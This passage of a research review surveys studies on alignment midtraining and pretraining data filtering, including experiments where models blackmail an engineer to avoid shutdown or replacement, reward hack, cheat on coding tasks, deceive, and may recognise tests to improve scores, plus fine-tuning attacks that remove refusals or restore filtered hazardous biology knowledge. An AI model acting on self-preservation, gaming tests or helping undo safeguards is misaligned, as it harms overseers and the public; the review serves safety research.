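The February 2026 version of the paper drops this claim. Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 728 million tokens of the same kinds of data, spread over 1.86 million conversations. This time, the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, whichever corpus they had trained on. They report no evidence of elasticity in this set-up. The results might differ because the earlier models saw a smaller set of synthetic documents, and only in midtraining.

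The new result is encouraging for post-training, because six times as much further training didn't wear away its effects. It shows less about pretraining. The positive model had nearly the same misalignment rate before and after post-training, so its rate would have stayed about the same even if the model had returned to its earlier behavior. The model with negative documents throughout would have been a more revealing case, since a full return would have raised its misalignment rate from about 21% to 51%. The fine-tuning was also not an adversarial test, because it was harmless by design and reused multiple-choice data from midtraining.

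### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of negative documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

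On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained with positive documents was the most aligned, and the model trained with negative documents was the least aligned. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.

The pattern did not hold on seven tests that used chat conversations. These included tests of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five of the seven, positive and negative documents led to similar results. The positive documents led to better behaviour in the blackmail scenario, while the negative ones led to better results on a test of sustained concern for human well-being.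 Both models trained on the documents did at least as well on every test as the model trained without them.

OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, may help by making the subject more salient to the model. That might also explain why Tice and colleagues' negative model responded so well to post-training.

In the remaining tests, the models acted as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the positive documents did not meaningfully improve the model's alignment. The documents might still have helped if combined with safety training, which commercial models normally receive.

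### Midtraining on written principles

Developers increasingly write documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and they can build a midtraining corpus around such a document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. After some general fine-tuning, they tested the models in a fictional scenario where an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail.

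Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations, while in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training's effect depended partly on the name.

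The researchers also checked whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and trained all four to be harmless. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth. This is better evidence of persistence than a test straight after midtraining, but the later training rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents described, so the result doesn't show what would happen if later training were neutral or hostile to that behaviour.

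Fine-tuning also improved behavior in situations unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's rate of misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests, which put the model in situations quite different from giving advice. The researchers did not compare how well this improvement and the one from documents survive an attack.

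In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test using an invented set of rules. In their fictional world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter that shares out work fairly, for instance by favouring crews with fewer voyages that year, or it can hire the cheapest crew. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

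When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, usually acted on the motive from its midtraining. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after midtraining on the same amount about profit. The fine-tuning examples alone could not have taught it which motive to prefer. Baines and colleagues credit Li, Wichers and colleagues with first showing that midtraining can shape what a model learns from ambiguous examples. That earlier work was on Model Spec Midtraining, a method that trains a model on documents about its developer's specification.

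Rules that appeared only in midtraining carried over less reliably. In a second experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version midtrained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

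In another setting, based on a fictional version of Python, fine-tuning models on half of the rules made them follow the other half less often. If a developer midtrains a model on a long specification but then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of only part of it, the model may therefore follow the rest less often.

### Why the effect might fade

The studies differ in their data, amount of text, timing, later training and tests, and each of these could explain some of the disagreement.

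Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario documents may have worked much better than fictional stories about good AIs mainly because the scenarios closely resembled the test. Anthropic's stories did help, even in situations they didn't describe, but Anthropic used larger models and combined the stories with documents that explained a particular assistant's character and values. OpenAI tried only Tice and colleagues' scenarios, so its negative result may not apply to other kinds of documents.

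OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, an extra stage of 500 million tokens had nearly eliminated misaligned answers before post-training, but a larger model trained on more text might need more. But adding documents may not be enough. Baines and colleagues tried up to a billion tokens of midtraining and found that even large changes in the amount affected behaviour less than changing which motive the fine-tuning examples favoured.

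Timing seems to matter less. Tice and colleagues got the best results after post-training when they added the documents throughout pretraining, but adding them only in a short stage at the end worked nearly as well with less than a tenth as many documents. Nobody appears to have tested early insertion in a model the size of OpenAI's, so timing could matter more at that scale.

Baines and colleagues found more direct evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the effect. They trained versions of Gemma 4 26B on ambiguous examples by two methods. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter-midtrained model chose the charter's crew 34 percentage points more often than a control model, but with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. On ambiguous tasks, choosing the cheapest crew earns full reward, and comparing prices may be easier to learn than applying several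 rules.

When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew. It had retained at least some of the information from midtraining but did not act on it. In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and did not erase the benefit, so the behaviour being rewarded probably matters as much as the training method.

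Reinforcement learning can't fully explain OpenAI's results. The choice of test must also matter, because the same three models, after the same training, still differed on Tice and colleagues' questions but hardly at all on the agent tests. A multiple-choice question states both actions in full, so a model may learn to pick the one that matches how the good AI in its training documents behaves, without becoming less likely to deceive in a long task. OpenAI adds that documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising tests, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

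### Training in the opposite direction

Baines and colleagues also tested the effect of making a small part of the later training conflict with the midtraining. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the other motive. The charter-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air then chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. The profit-midtrained version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The opposing examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining.

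The other 98% of the examples fitted either motive, so the 164 replacements were the only fine-tuning examples that showed the model which to follow. That makes the result less surprising, but it also shows that the midtraining had little influence compared with direct examples. The model trained with the replacements also chose the charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive, whereas the model trained with only ambiguous examples kept choosing it at higher prices.

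In ordinary conversation, the two charter-midtrained models were almost indistinguishable. Both could recite the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Asking the models about their values would therefore not have revealed the change. The opposing examples contained nothing harmful, so a provider screening for harmful content would have had no reason to reject them.

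The experiment is limited because assigning crews in a fictional world is much simpler than being honest, and because Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also cite a study by Cho, Tice and colleagues in which midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

An appendix to Tice and colleagues' paper contains the nearest thing to an adversarial test of alignment pretraining. They fine-tuned their four main models on the kinds of bad medical, financial and sports advice that can cause emergent misalignment. Each dataset made all four models broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus consistently gave more protection than the others. After fine-tuning, the positive model, which had started far more aligned, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as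 ruler of the world.

Tice and colleagues compared the models after fine-tuning, so a disposition from pretraining might still have delayed the effect of fine-tuning by raising the number of harmful examples needed. They also did not test prefilling or try to remove refusals directly.

Training on documents written to prevent emergent misalignment has had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether such documents could keep a model that learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work is scored, from becoming malicious in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, but the documents did not have the intended effect. The model had already gone through post-training before it was trained on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about documents introduced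 earlier.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a related idea. They invented a new token and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AIs may behave badly when the token is present but remain aligned otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that skipped the midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

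These gains did not hold up reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Even without the token, prompts that resembled those used in the harmful training brought back some of the bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no midtraining, worked at least as well. The developer adds a system prompt during fine-tuning that tells the model to give harmful advice, then removes the prompt before release.

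Both methods require whoever runs the fine-tuning to include the right text in the system prompt. A provider could add it to a customer's training data, but an attacker who has the weights would have no reason to.

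## Is missing knowledge harder to restore than refusal is to remove?

Teaching a model something it never learned takes far more fine-tuning than removing its refusals, at least in models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The difference depends on how researchers measure recovery and whether the model can work out the missing facts from what it did learn. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt.

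### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

When a safety-trained model refuses to explain something, it usually still contains the information. An attacker only has to stop it from refusing, so the training examples don't need to include the information the attacker wants. The ten examples that overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals included none of the requests it was later tested on.

If the model never read about the subject, the attacker has to teach it. That takes accurate text, the expertise to find or write it, and enough training for the model to learn the facts. Developers who filter pretraining data hope to make attackers do this work.

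Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, called unlearning, but this seems mostly to hide the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo unlearning.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone develop a weapon. As a proxy, they used knowledge that experts consider related to such work but fairly harmless in itself. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens.

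The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the hazardous subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the corpus, stay in without further checks. A small classifier is then used to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Because the word search takes so little computing, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

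In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Many of these were harmless. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A milder version used the classifier in midtraining only, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

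The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second version, they presented the options separately and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

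| Pretraining corpus | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, although some of that margin may come from skill at eliminating wrong answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

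### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the hazardous subjects, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. They also applied circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. This worked about as well as filtering before the attack, but under attack filtering lasted more than ten times as long as such post-training safeguards.

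Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This gives filtering an important advantage over refusals, which harmless fine-tuning can weaken. Training on Wikipedia can revive knowledge that is still in the weights, but it can't add specialised facts that the articles don't contain.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think data may be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP tests and accompanying datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But once someone published a suitable dataset, other attackers could use it for free.

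The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. It answered 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, answered 65%. A filter may have to be more thorough to keep the knowledge out of a stronger model.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did help against this, because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text as well as with its recall.

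Combining the two defences also improved resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of the model's activations, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about its own project, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible defence only when people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. The failure of the combined defence supports this view.

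How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could read the source directly, so the model may add little. But a model that can explain and combine sources might still add a lot, and a test based on single abstracts doesn't measure that. For a closed model, the weakness could be useful, because a provider could train one filtered model and let only vetted scientists connect it to a database of sensitive research.

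O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents about the hazardous subjects to midtraining. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, and so better at guessing.

### Filtering by AI companies

Anthropic has published results for models of an undisclosed "medium" size. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured how much of a model's knowledge survived with a score that takes guessing into account:

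score = (accuracy with filtering − accuracy by chance) / (accuracy without filtering − accuracy by chance)

The filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Chance is 25%, so the model kept 5.8 of 8.7 points above chance, or about 67% of the measurable knowledge. By the same formula, the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* left about 58% on the multiple-choice questions and none on the version with options scored separately. This comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and models.

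Chen and colleagues found it harder than they expected to choose a good filter. On artificial test documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model answered the hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained on unfiltered data. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge.

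OpenAI also filters some of its pretraining data. The company's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says the filtering focused especially on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that none of the leading developers has published exactly what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. There is therefore little public evidence about filtering in the largest models.

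### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole text, even if only one paragraph is a problem. As an example of what such a filter can miss, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

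They expressed the effect as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, but its scores on unrelated subjects did not. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

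Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. This decline was slower for filtering than for unlearning, but the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs may still not keep up with the amount of pretraining as models grow.

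Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training against the unwanted knowledge. They removed the fifth of the corpus most related to medicine, then occasionally reversed the normal training update on some of the removed documents to make them less likely. The table shows how much medical text models with about a billion parameters needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

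| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 and raised loss on general text only slightly. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it multiplied the work by about three. Performance fell more in biology than in other retained subjects, but less than in medicine.

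The result for document filtering seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. An attack of 0.10 million tokens is about 0.0005% of that model's pretraining, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack equal to about 0.06% of theirs. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning enough facts to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi report that models whose loss was harder to bring down also did worse on medical questions, but they define the attacker's budget by loss alone. Their figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how much text it takes to restore usable knowledge.

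### What a model can infer

Filtering fails if the remaining data lets the model work out what the developer removed. Li and colleagues, who developed the reflection method for pretraining, studied this by building an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld. It contains invented relationships between compounds and their health effects, some of them harmful. They count a statement as unsafe only if it starts from a harmful effect and names a compound that causes it, because it then answers someone who wants to cause that effect. They treat a statement that starts from a compound and gives its harmful side effect as ordinary medical information.

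They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly, so the test was whether an attack could elicit the harmful answers.

| Treatment of unsafe statements | ASR with prefilling | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| Rewritten with warnings | 43.00% | 62.00% |
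| Removed, along with all other mentions of harmful effects | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts added | 7.60% | 2.20% |

The models in the first row had never seen an unsafe statement, yet they often gave the harmful answer under attack. They had read the same facts in the other direction, and had presumably learned to reverse statements from seeing safe effects described in both directions.

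Removing every mention of harmful effects solved this, but it cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since a model that has never read about side effects can't warn anyone about them. With the safety verdicts, accuracy was 75.00%, but the knowledge stays in the model for an attacker who can disable the verdicts.

The findings of MedSafetyWorld and *Deep Ignorance* are compatible because their filters removed different things. MedSafetyWorld's basic filter removed one way of stating a fact but left the fact in the corpus. *Deep Ignorance*'s stricter filter removed whole documents on the subject, including many harmless ones, so it was closer to removing all related data. Specialised science is also harder to reconstruct. A model can reverse a statement about a side effect in one step, but it can't easily deduce the result of a particular laboratory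 experiment from a general textbook.

Broad filtering may still remove useful knowledge in the real world. Medicine is the only subject in MedSafetyWorld, so removing harmful effects deletes a large part of all the knowledge there. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* cover subjects from law to common sense, so a loss confined to one branch of biology would barely change the scores. The paper's separate biology test left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions, so a virologist might notice a loss that the average scores don't show.

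More capable models may also infer more from the same data. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again at larger scales if models learn a dangerous skill from a few passages the filter missed or from examples in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The published experiments don't rule this out, because the largest filtered models of known size have about 7 billion.

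### Ability without values

Filtering limits what a model can do but doesn't train it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them pretrained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. But it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Maini and colleagues likewise found that pretraining on only the safest documents did not make refusals last longer.

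O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours differ because answering a technical question requires precise facts from a small number of documents, while a model can try to comply with a harmful request without any particular facts. Removing those documents can therefore prevent a model from answering the question, but it can learn to try to comply from almost any example of following instructions. They caution that these two models are small.

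Filtering can still affect how easily a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might find it hard to teach such a model to refuse questions on one filtered subject and answer them on another.

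Filtering might also reduce a model's ability to act on bad values. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work, hoping to make models less able and less inclined to do so. A filter could easily achieve only one of these aims. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI made models choose misaligned actions less often, but their test listed both the aligned and misaligned options, so it could not show whether the models had become worse at deception.
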